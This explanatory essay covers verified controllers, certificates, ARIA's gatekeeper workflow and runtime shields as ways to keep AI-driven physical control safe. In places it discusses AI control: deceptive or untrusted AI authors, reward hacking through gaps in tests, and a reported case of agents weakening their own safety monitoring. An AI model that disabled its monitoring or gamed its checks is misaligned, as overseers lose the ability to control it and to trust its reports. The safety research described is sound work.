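# AI-written verified controllers in place of AI acting directly in the control loop

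## What a verified controller is and what its proof covers

A verified controller is a program that controls a physical system and comes with a mathematical proof about how that system will behave. Researchers have worked out such proofs for cars, trains, aircraft and robots, mostly by hand. Capable AI systems give verified controllers a new use. An AI that can run a cooling plant or keep aircraft apart could choose every action itself, or it could write a controller, submit it to a checker before anyone switches it on, and take no part while it runs. Whether writing a controller is worth the extra work depends on what the proof establishes, which the example of a vehicle approaching an obstacle can show.

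### A vehicle and an obstacle

The vehicle drives in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle. The vehicle is the *plant*, the system under control. A *controller* (or policy) is a rule that maps measurements to the next action. Here it uses the speed v and the distance s to the obstacle to set the acceleration. The *control loop* consists of measuring, choosing an action and applying it, and it repeats at least once every T seconds. Between decisions, the vehicle keeps the last commanded acceleration.

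A proof needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the plant and its surroundings can behave. In this one, the distance s shrinks at the rate v, the engine accelerates the vehicle by at most A, the brakes slow it by at least b, and braking never makes it roll backwards. The *specification*, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do, is that s never falls below zero.

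When may the vehicle accelerate? In the worst case it accelerates fully for the whole of T and only then gets the chance to brake. In that time it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches the speed v + AT, from which it needs a further (v + AT)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two and collecting terms gives the safe distance:

d = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

The first term is the stopping distance from the present speed. The second is the distance added by one more cycle of acceleration, which is the distance travelled during that cycle plus the extra braking distance due to the higher speed. At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), with b = 6 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the terms are 33.3 m and 2.7 m, so d is about 36.0 m.

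*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) derives this condition for wheeled robots and proves that it is sufficient on both curved and straight paths. The condition also gives the maximum speed for a given clearance. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a control decision every 0.05 s may travel at up to 1.48 m/s in a corridor with 1.25 m of clearance, but only 0.61 m/s in a doorway with 0.25 m.

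The controller follows at once: accelerate only if s is at least d, otherwise brake.

### Why looking one cycle ahead is enough

The test covers only one cycle, but the vehicle stays safe in every later one because each cycle preserves the property s ≥ v²/(2b), which means the vehicle has enough room to stop. Suppose the property holds when a cycle begins. The vehicle accelerates only if it has at least d metres, which is enough room to stop after up to T seconds of full acceleration. If it brakes for a time t, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance both shrink by vt − bt²/2, so the difference between them stays constant until the vehicle halts. Either way, the property holds when the next cycle begins, and the same argument applies to that cycle. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, s is never negative either, so the vehicle never passes the obstacle.

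Take a vehicle at 20 m/s with 36.1 m to go. It passes the test and accelerates. A tenth of a second later it is doing 20.2 m/s with 34.09 m left, and needs 34.00 m to stop. The safe distance at the new speed is 36.7 m, so it brakes, and comes to rest about 9 cm short. (A vehicle that starts with exactly d may stop touching the obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues demand strictly more than d for that reason.)

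A property of this kind is an *invariant*, meaning that it holds at the start and no step of the system can break it. To prove a controller safe with an invariant, one checks that every allowed starting state satisfies it, that one cycle preserves it, and that it implies the specification. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, treated the same example with a stoplight in place of the obstacle. He showed that braking keeps the car short of the light if and only if this invariant holds, that is, if v² is at most 2b times the remaining distance, so no controller can stop the car in time once it exceeds that limit.

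The guarantee has no time limit, unlike the results of a simulation or of some other kinds of formal analysis. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that many tools analyze the control loop only over a fixed time horizon, often seconds, whereas a cruise control must stay safe however long the trip is.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. In the robot proofs of Mitsch and colleagues, the theorem prover carried out 85% of the steps automatically, but the researchers had to supply the invariants. Checking a proposed invariant is comparatively routine. A *certificate* is an object like this that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose validity implies that the specification holds in the model.

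### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Control theory's two standard certificates replace a question about infinitely many trajectories with inequalities that must hold at each state, so nobody has to compute any trajectories.

A *barrier certificate* proves that a system stays out of trouble. Write x for the state of the plant (the list of numbers that describes it, such as position and speed) and f(x) for the rate at which the state changes under the chosen controller. A function B is a barrier certificate if

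- B(x) ≥ 0 at every allowed starting state,
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state,
- ∇B(x) · f(x) > 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The gradient ∇B(x) lists the rates at which B changes with each component of x. Its product with f(x) is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. The third condition therefore makes B rise at every point of the boundary, so a system that starts on the allowed side cannot cross it.

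*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model proposed both the controller and the barrier. The plant has two state variables, starts somewhere in a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The first two conditions hold because the starting disc lies inside this circle and the forbidden disc lies outside it. The third is harder to prove. The proof shows that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, showed that the first two conditions have no counterexamples. The proof assistant Lean, which accepts a proof only after a small trusted core has checked it, confirmed the third.

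For the vehicle, the function B = s − v²/(2b) has the same role, and B ≥ 0 is the invariant from before. Because the controller acts in steps, the boundary condition becomes a requirement that if B is at least zero at one decision, it stays so until the next.

A system can be safe without doing anything useful, as Platzer illustrates with a car that never moves. To prove that a system settles at a target state, engineers use a *Lyapunov function*, which behaves like stored energy draining away. For a system x′ = f(x) with its target at x = 0, a function V qualifies if V(0) = 0 and, at every other state, V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0. Suppose the controller of a cooling plant makes the temperature error x shrink at the rate kx, for some positive k. Then V = x² works, because it changes at the rate −2kx², which is negative until the error is gone. If the last condition holds only with ≤, engineers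 can still use V to prove that a system starting near its target stays near it, but not that it converges to the target.

Often the conditions hold only in some neighbourhood of the target. One then looks for a level c such that the set of states where V(x) ≤ c is bounded and lies inside that neighbourhood. Because V cannot rise, a system that starts in this set stays in it and settles at the target. The *region of attraction* is the set of all states from which the system settles at its target, and the set where V(x) ≤ c is a proven part of it.

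### What the proof takes for granted

All of this is mathematics about a model. Mitsch and colleagues say that verification can show that a model contains no errors of the specified kind, but cannot show that the model is realistic. For the vehicle, the gap between the model and reality consists of a few specific assumptions.

The brakes must deliver at least the value b that the controller uses. The theorem holds for every positive b, but the onboard program uses a specific number, and the guarantee fails if worn pads or ice bring the true value below it. The sensor must detect the obstacle and report its distance correctly, or with a known maximum error. An error of up to half a metre in the vehicle's position, for instance, adds half a metre to d.

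The controller must also react within a bounded time. If it may take arbitrarily long, it might never run, so no distance is safe. In the example, increasing T from 0.1 s to 1 s increases d from 36.0 m to 61.3 m. Finally, the program must do what the rule requires. The proof concerns exact real numbers, but the vehicle runs compiled code with rounded arithmetic, so someone has to show separately that the code follows the rule.

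The proof also needs assumptions about the obstacle. If the obstacle can approach at up to 2 m/s, the vehicle must leave another 6.9 m for the obstacle's movement during the 3.47 s of worst-case reaction and braking. The specification also has to change, because no controller can stop a moving object from running into a parked car. Mitsch and colleagues use a weaker requirement, "passive safety", which allows a collision only while the robot is standing still.

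A proof can be valid but worthless if it rests on a careless assumption about the controller's surroundings. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a model that chooses a new position for the obstacle in each cycle and discards any position closer than the vehicle's minimum braking distance. The controller only has to avoid passing the obstacle within the current cycle, at whatever speed, because the model moves the obstacle back to at least the braking distance in the next one. The controller can therefore be proved safe even though a car using it would crash.

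The usual defence is to make the model pessimistic. In the braking example, b is a lower bound, while A and T are upper bounds, so the proof still covers a vehicle with better brakes or a faster computer. A model loose enough to include everything the real system can do is a *sound over-approximation*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme for AI safety based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that connects them, and it calls for this kind of over-approximation wherever feasible. Pessimism can also make a controller too restrictive. The simple rule above allows nothing between full acceleration and full braking. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a refined rule that tests the robot's proposed acceleration, so the robot can slow down gently.

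Together the assumptions define the *verified envelope*, which is the set of states, disturbances and plant properties for which the proof holds. The vehicle's envelope contains every state with s ≥ v²/(2b), provided that the brakes give at least 6 m/s² of deceleration, the engine gives at most 2 m/s² of acceleration, the controller decides at least every 0.1 s, the measurements are exact and the obstacle does not move. The vehicle may well be safe outside this envelope, but the proof does not show that it is.

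The envelopes of real systems have the same form but list more conditions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) identifies where the climb and descend advice of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for large aircraft, is provably safe. Its theorem assumes that the pilot responds to a first advisory within five seconds and with at least a quarter of gravitational acceleration, that the other aircraft holds its vertical speed, and that the relative horizontal velocity of the two aircraft stays constant. The theorem gives no guarantee for encounters that begin outside the safe region.

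### Three arrangements

The most direct way to use an AI is to put it in the control loop, where it chooses each action. Ten times a second, it reads the speed and the distance and sets the acceleration. The grounds for trusting it are its training and its test record.

In another arrangement, the AI still proposes every action, but a *shield*, a small verified component, blocks or replaces unsafe proposals. For the vehicle, the shield only has to compare s with d and brake when the distance is too short. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) includes a simulated example in which a verified safety controller passes on the main controller's commands for 4.15 s, then brakes at 5 m/s² because the next command fails its safety check. The proof covers the shield and does not depend on how the AI chooses its proposals.

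In the remaining arrangement, the AI writes the controller, a checker verifies it against the world model before deployment, and the controller then runs without the AI.

The delivered controller may be a few lines of readable rules or a neural network, and the AI that acts directly in the loop may also be a neural network. They differ in when and how the check takes place. Teuber and colleagues begin with a proven set of permitted actions, much like the braking rule, and derive from it a formula for which accelerations are admissible at a given distance and speed. A shield evaluates such a formula in every cycle on the one action just proposed. Teuber and colleagues instead prove, before deployment, that the network's output satisfies the formula for every input within the invariant. The safety proof then covers the network for unlimited time, and no component has to monitor it for unsafe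 choices as long as the model of the physical system holds.

For a cruise control, their tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to either complete such a proof or list all the regions where the network fails. One network that they trained to steer an airship performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could not cope with certain unlikely gusts. They also examined eight networks for aircraft collision avoidance, in encounters where the other aircraft flies level. Two passed, and for the other six the tool mapped every region of the input space in which the network's advice could lead to an avoidable near-collision.

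## The case for having AI deliver a verified controller

In most of the examples so far, specialists wrote the model, supplied the invariant and built a controller to maintain it. Proponents of AI-written controllers want AI to do most of this work. They also think a capable AI is safer writing a controller than acting in the control loop. The idea of separating the AI that develops a system from the system that runs is older than the idea of automating the proofs, and it didn't originally involve proofs.

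### The developer and the product

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed picturing advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as a single agent that pursues goals and rewrites itself. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a machine part, or developing a new service. Together, the services could eventually do whatever a general agent could do, although none of them would have to be a general agent.

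Drexler gave practical reasons for separating the development of an AI product from its use. A translation service does not need to include the machinery for developing AI. Developers can use far more data, computation and time than the product could use while running. They can also learn from every deployed copy at once, as when the makers of self-driving cars collect millions of miles of experience a day. Perhaps most importantly, engineers can test a stable, single-purpose product extensively before they release it. For a cooling plant, this would mean an AI studies the plant for weeks, delivers a control program and stops.

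Drexler asked for testing and validation at the handover and warned that making new services easy to develop would also help people who want to build dangerous ones. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that his model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not expected.

### Proof in place of testing

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a similar division with a stricter handover. They worry that an adversary more intelligent than a system's testers may find a case the testers missed. Even such an adversary cannot prove a false theorem. In their scheme, AI systems discover the algorithms and knowledge that a task needs, then write them up as *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a formal proof that running it meets a specification. Computers would run only programs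 with valid proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that because a computer has finitely many states, some sequence of events must violate any safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that sequence. The argument shows that a safe program has a proof in principle, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a program may be safe even though nobody has proved it. The argument also concerns computers, whereas the safety of a controller depends on a physical plant that nobody can describe completely.

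They expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. In their view, a network's strength is learning. Its output changes smoothly with its parameters, so training can improve it in small steps, while a search through possible programs must jump between discrete alternatives. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it. A language model might write that software directly, or another AI might extract the algorithm from the trained network.

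Tegmark and Omohundro predict that the replacement would not reduce performance. Their evidence is thin, a finding that older methods beat networks at basic tasks such as interpolation in a few dimensions. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both of them, are more cautious, because a good policy can be far more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than any policy that plays chess well. A readable world model may therefore be easier to write than a readable controller, and they leave it to experiment to determine which is easier in a given domain. Teuber and colleagues verified networks directly, which also weakens the reason for excluding networks, at least for plants with few state variables.

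### The form of the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues gathered such proposals under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. Their formal definition has four parts:

- a policy π, which chooses actions from past observations and actions,
- a world model m, which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation,
- a specification φ, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model,
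- a verifier V, which computes or estimates that number.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range. The world model returns a set of distributions to represent two kinds of uncertainty. A single distribution can describe how often a gust of a given strength occurs. If nobody knows how often, the model can include many distributions, and the guarantee must hold for each of them.

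The number may be a probability of harm, for which the verifier supplies an upper bound. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), asks for a bound that holds over an infinite family I of plausible starting conditions:

for every C in I, P(the trajectory is unsafe, given C) ≤ p

The theorem about the vehicle and the obstacle has this form. Its I contains every state in which the vehicle has room to stop, and its p is zero as long as the model holds. A power grid faces random demand and weather, so its p would be a small positive number over a stated period.

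A test report supports a weaker claim. The evaluator tries a finite set of cases and counts the failures, which gives little evidence about cases outside the set. Averages can also hide failures, as they did for the airship network of Teuber and colleagues. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. One may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. (At 95% confidence, the upper bound is about three failures per million miles.) Even this conclusion holds only while conditions match those of the test, and human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

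Proponents also cite bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports engineering with mathematical models, but engineers reached that rate without machine-checked proofs.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A level 7 verifier first checks the cases where failure seems most likely. It would cover every case if it ran forever, but after a finite time nobody knows how much it has missed. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above. ARIA's programme chose to accept level 7 as well, so some of what it would have called guarantees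 are weaker than the proofs in the previous section.

### ARIA's gatekeeper workflow, step by step

Dalrymple's thesis describes a *gatekeeper*, a workflow that lets an AI system operate only with a checked safety guarantee. One of his candidate applications is balancing an electricity grid.

The work begins with the world model and the specification. AI systems extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers, and propose pieces of a model. Grid engineers correct and audit these pieces, so the modelling language must be readable by people as well as suitable for proofs. The specification refers to outcomes in the world, and might limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

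Developers next build a controller that is easy to verify. They turn a powerful general model into a specialised network, for instance by pruning it or by *distillation*, training a smaller network to imitate it. Whenever the verifier finds a situation where the controller breaks the specification, the developers can add that situation to the training data and try again.

Another AI searches for a proof that the controller keeps within the permitted risk. If it succeeds, it outputs a certificate. The barrier certificates of the previous section have a counterpart for systems with random disturbances, the *supermartingale*. In its simplest form this is a function B of the state that

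- is never negative,
- is at least 1 at every unsafe state,
- does not rise on average from one step to the next.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of B at the start. If B is at most 0.001 at every permitted starting state, its average can never exceed 0.001. At most one run in a thousand can then reach a state where B is 1 or more, so the guarantee holds with p = 0.001. Persistent disturbances may make B rise by a small amount c per step on average. The bound over n steps then becomes the starting value plus cn, so it is useful only for a limited period. In his thesis, Dalrymple also asks for guarantees over a finite horizon.

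A small, formally verified proof checker then examines the certificate. If the certificate is invalid, the checker returns a counterexample or an error message and the search continues. If the certificate is valid, people still decide whether the proven level of risk is acceptable and whether to deploy the controller.

The thesis also calls for a *backup controller*, which takes over when verification of the main controller fails. It performs less well than the main controller but has stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations. A *runtime monitor* checks whether sensor data still fit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a monitor needs a backup to switch to because nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car.

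They also suggest approving a controller for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten decisions a second and an ε of one in a million, this lower limit is 96% for an hour and 42% for a day. Critics of the world model question whether anyone can know ε for a real plant.

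When checking every case in advance would take too much computation, Dalrymple allows a fast verifier to run inside the controller and check decisions as they arise. This makes the verifier a form of shield.

The programme aimed to show in simulation that a learned controller for a complex, important system could have verifiable safety bounds and still beat uncertified baselines on both performance and resilience to adverse events. An organisation would then run such a controller in production. Dalrymple justifies this target by arguing that safety makes no difference unless people accept the safe system as a substitute for less safe ones. He hoped that rival AI developers might even agree to use their strongest systems only for applications with safety guarantees, if these applications yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI and the research to make wider use safe took less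 than 15 years. Both thresholds come from a simplified game-theoretic model.

### Why an untrusted AI can be the author

An AI can search for proofs without being trusted, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while the time to check one grows only linearly. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python program that can check proofs from all of mainstream mathematics, written in the formal proof language Metamath. They let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. A careless or deceptive AI can waste time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the checker has a flaw. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that proofs are good training signals. An AI rewarded for passing tests can learn to exploit gaps in the tests, which is much harder when it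 must prove correctness for all cases.

The proof checker verifies only that the conclusion follows from the model and the specification. A proof based on the faulty obstacle model described earlier, which moved the obstacle out of the way between cycles, would pass any proof checker. In ARIA's workflow, AI also helps write the model and the specification, and no comparably strong automatic check exists for that work. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI assisting them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (May 2026), Ammann accepts that as proof search scales up, more of the trust rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully. Proof checking therefore reduces the amount of work that people have to trust, but the remaining work is the hardest to check. An untrusted AI might also favour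 some permitted behaviours over others for its own reasons, which matters more the more often it rewrites the controller.

Outsiders can do part of this audit. A developer who relies on a proof has to state the assumptions and the accepted level of risk, and a regulator can dispute them one by one. In the braking example, the regulator could ask whether 6 m/s² is realistic on a wet road. Someone inspecting a network's training has no such precise question to ask. Dalrymple and colleagues add that rivals that distrust each other can each check the same certificate. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which states could ratify largely because each side could verify the other's activities. Ammann notes that the other party also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question and not some other one.

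The delivered controller also has a fixed scope, since it only reads certain measurements and sets certain actuators. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported two cases in which live agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. A braking rule does not interpret instructions and has no access to its monitor. Its makers can still get the rule wrong, but they can check it for errors before the vehicle moves.

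Finally, the cost can be spread over many uses. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a company must pay for a thorough set of tests again with each new AI system, which tempts it to test less thoroughly. Specifications and verification methods can be reused for later systems at a much lower cost. The same world model of a physical plant can serve for every controller proposed for it, and one verified controller can run on thousands of identical machines. The first model may still be expensive, and a new kind of plant needs a new one. Ammann also acknowledges that the effort of proof has grown steeply with the size of the system in the past, and the programme is betting that AI will change this.

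### How the programme changed

ARIA committed £59m to the programme, which began in mid-2024, and reserved £18m for the machine-learning part of the workflow. According to an archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £18m was to go to a single non-profit, and up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. ARIA planned for the work to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

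In November 2025 ARIA stopped the selection. Dalrymple said the latest AI models had each been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA moved the £18m to tools for writing models and checking proofs, and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. As a new demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

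According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview, the agency then dropped the planned second call for physical and operational systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. The original plan was to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat interface. It was based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Dalrymple became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director.

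ARIA dropped the central test before anyone had run it, so its decision is not evidence that certified controllers lose to uncertified ones. It cancelled the award because it expects general-purpose AI to acquire the necessary skills without special training, which supports one part of the case. The hope of an agreement among developers has weakened, however. Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and she now emphasises making society more resilient instead.

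Ammann's thesis keeps control systems as a later goal. It describes a closed-loop system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, whose combined behaviour is certified for safety, robustness and performance. The proof has to cover the combination because parts that work alone may still fail when control passes from one to another. In the braking example, a backup that brakes fully is safe only if the monitor switches to it while the vehicle still has room to stop. Ammann also concedes that a closed-form proof of stability for a neural network controlling a power grid may be out of reach. She proposes training a second network to serve as the certificate, as a Lyapunov function would, and using a small trusted checker to confirm that it is valid.

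The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will hold another call for applications that year. ARIA's *Funded projects* page currently advertises rolling funding for the cybersecurity track.

### What the application teams produced

ARIA had already funded a first round of application projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice of 2024 offered £5.4m to around ten teams. The teams would identify users' needs, collect data and design evaluations, and two to four teams would then build working systems. ARIA cancelled the second phase, which ended its planned route to a working system. None of the published results is a deployed verified controller.

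The University of Oxford's SAGEflex project deals with small energy devices at the edge of the grid, such as batteries. Small changes in how people use these devices could together provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. A central computer cannot feasibly dispatch so many devices, so researchers have turned to *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many learned controllers coordinate. Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* says that grid operators have not adopted such controllers because they lack safety guarantees. This supports ARIA's premise that certification could open markets that are closed to ordinary learned control.

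The team planned to build test problems of increasing size and a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and later to connect the platform to the gatekeeper workflow. PSAL Oxford, the laboratory that runs the project, lists two main results on its *ARIA SAGEflex* page. One is GradMAP, a 2026 learning method that coordinates large populations of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The other is a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency. Both are advances in control, but the page mentions no safety certificate for either.

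ARIA's call also named transport and telecommunications, but the programme overview describes results from only one team, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The start-up HASH leads this project, called SAILS. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for the gatekeeper approach. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems that would cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

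## The case for a live AI controller behind a verified shield

Dalrymple wanted a proven limit on the risk from the deployed AI controller itself. Safety engineers of an older school leave the capable controller unverified and in the loop, and prove only that a small protective component will keep the controller from causing a specified harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why engineers might settle for a shield around an AI controller. Conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component works, which nobody has for a large neural network. Testing cannot replace that understanding, because airliners may suffer a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a test that long would take one aircraft about 115,000 years. A conventional guard, however, can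 be small enough to understand. Using one this way is known as *run-time assurance*, and they note that the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, endorsed it.

### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which describes the *Simplex architecture*. His later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified component stops it from altering the items and checks that its output is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead.

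A physical plant is less forgiving, because nobody can always tell whether a command is correct before carrying it out. Simplex therefore tests whether the plant could still be saved afterwards. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, state the rule exactly. An unverified *advanced controller* normally runs the plant, and a verified backup controller stands by. A state is *recoverable* if the backup could take over there and keep the plant safe forever. At each decision, a switching module computes every state that the plant could reach under the current command before the next decision. The advanced controller keeps control only if

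- none of these states is unsafe, and
- every state in which the plant could be at the next decision is recoverable.

Otherwise the backup takes over. The plant is therefore always in a state from which the backup can recover it when the module makes a decision.

For the vehicle and the obstacle, the backup is full braking, and the recoverable states are those with s ≥ v²/(2b). If the AI proposes an acceleration a, it keeps control only if

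s ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

At 20 m/s, this requires 36.0 m for full acceleration but only 35.3 m for holding speed. With 35.5 m left, the AI may hold its speed but not accelerate.

Finding the recoverable states is the hard part, because the backup may take any length of time to overcome the plant's momentum. Exploring all future states takes a lot of computation, and the estimates become looser the further ahead they reach. Yang and colleagues instead compute a barrier certificate for the plant under the backup controller and use an SMT solver to check it for errors. The module then has to look only one decision ahead.

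Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747. Under the main controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the region where the simpler controller can keep it stable. Confidence in the simpler controller came largely from more than 25 years of service.

### Black-box Simplex

Even a simple backup can be hard to verify if the plant is nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks each of the backup's plans while the system runs, so the backup itself does not need to be verified. A plan is a sequence of commands that begins with the advanced controller's proposal and ends in a behavior that can safely continue forever. A car might stop at the roadside, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles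 that do not intersect. If the plan passes, the decision module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

Mehmood and colleagues simulated seven robots that start on a circle of radius 10 and head for the opposite side. They must stay at least 1.7 units apart, and they receive new commands every 0.3 seconds. At step 11, the advanced controller reads the robots' positions and velocities and proposes an acceleration for each robot. The backup planner adds a sequence of accelerations meant to lead the robots out of the circle, after which they coast. The decision module simulates the whole plan and finds that two robots would end up coasting along paths that cross. It discards the plan, including the proposed accelerations, and applies the next command of the stored plan instead. It then deletes that command,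 and a new cycle begins.

The advanced controller could regain control as soon as one of its proposals led to an acceptable plan. In this run the researchers let the stored plan continue to show that it kept the robots apart. In a harder test with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans, but every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The faulty component at step 11 was the backup planner, so the AI's proposal may have been harmless. The module doesn't need to identify which component failed. In another simulation, both controllers for a group of F-16s were unreliable. Neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft let two of three aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the smallest distance between aircraft was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500.

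Safety now depends on the module's check, and the published check for the robots misses some unsafe plans. It accepts a plan if the robots stay far enough apart while carrying it out and their paths do not cross afterwards. Two robots coasting past each other in opposite directions, on parallel lines one unit apart, would never cross paths but would still violate the 1.7-unit minimum distance. Computing each pair's closest approach would fix this.

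Some proponents of guaranteed safe AI have adopted this design. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that any guarantees from their programme will cover only short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that short periods can be enough. With a backup available, the verifier only has to show that the plant will stay recoverable for the next two or so steps, which is easier than proving that the AI will always act safely.

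### Shields computed in advance

Engineers can also work out before deployment which actions are safe in each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this for *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error. The paper treats control as a game against the environment. In each round, the environment produces an observation and the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if the plant ever enters an unsafe state.

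A computer solves the game by working backwards, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with a list of the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the plant into a listed state, whatever the controller does. When there are no more to add, the states not on the list form the *winning region*, where the controller can always keep the plant safe. The shield permits an action only if every possible response of the environment leaves the plant in this region.

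Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. Between these limits, the AI can learn which water levels save energy. The shield's designers don't need to know how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

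A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the controller chooses it. Replacement also works for a controller already trained without a shield. Since a shield that replaces actions needs only the proposed action and the state, it could guard a language model that picks from the same actions.

When a shield can't guarantee safety, it can still limit the probability of harm, but only over a finite period, because even a rare failure becomes almost certain given enough time. The shield must also track the risks already taken. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which the controller chooses, at each of four steps, between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of failure. The specification allows a total risk of 10%, so one risky action uses up all the allowed risk. A shield that considered only future risk could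 approve the risky action at every step, for a total risk of 34%.

Recent research aims to make shields easier to build and to extend them to robots. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the world model automatically from a simulated grid world, so the user never has to write or inspect it. The tool then computes the shield once, before training. In one test the controller must cross slippery ground without falling into lava, and in another it must escape a pursuer. Generating the model automatically works because the simulator already contains the exact rules of its world, which no physical plant supplies.

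Robots move through continuous space, so their shields cannot list every state. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2025) presents a shield verified in advance to find a safe action in every state. The paper tests it on robot navigation and on a simulation with several moving agents, where it did not reduce the controller's success rate. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) proves a strict limit on the probability of harm during and after training, provided the designers know the part of the plant's behaviour that affects safety.

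### Safety filters

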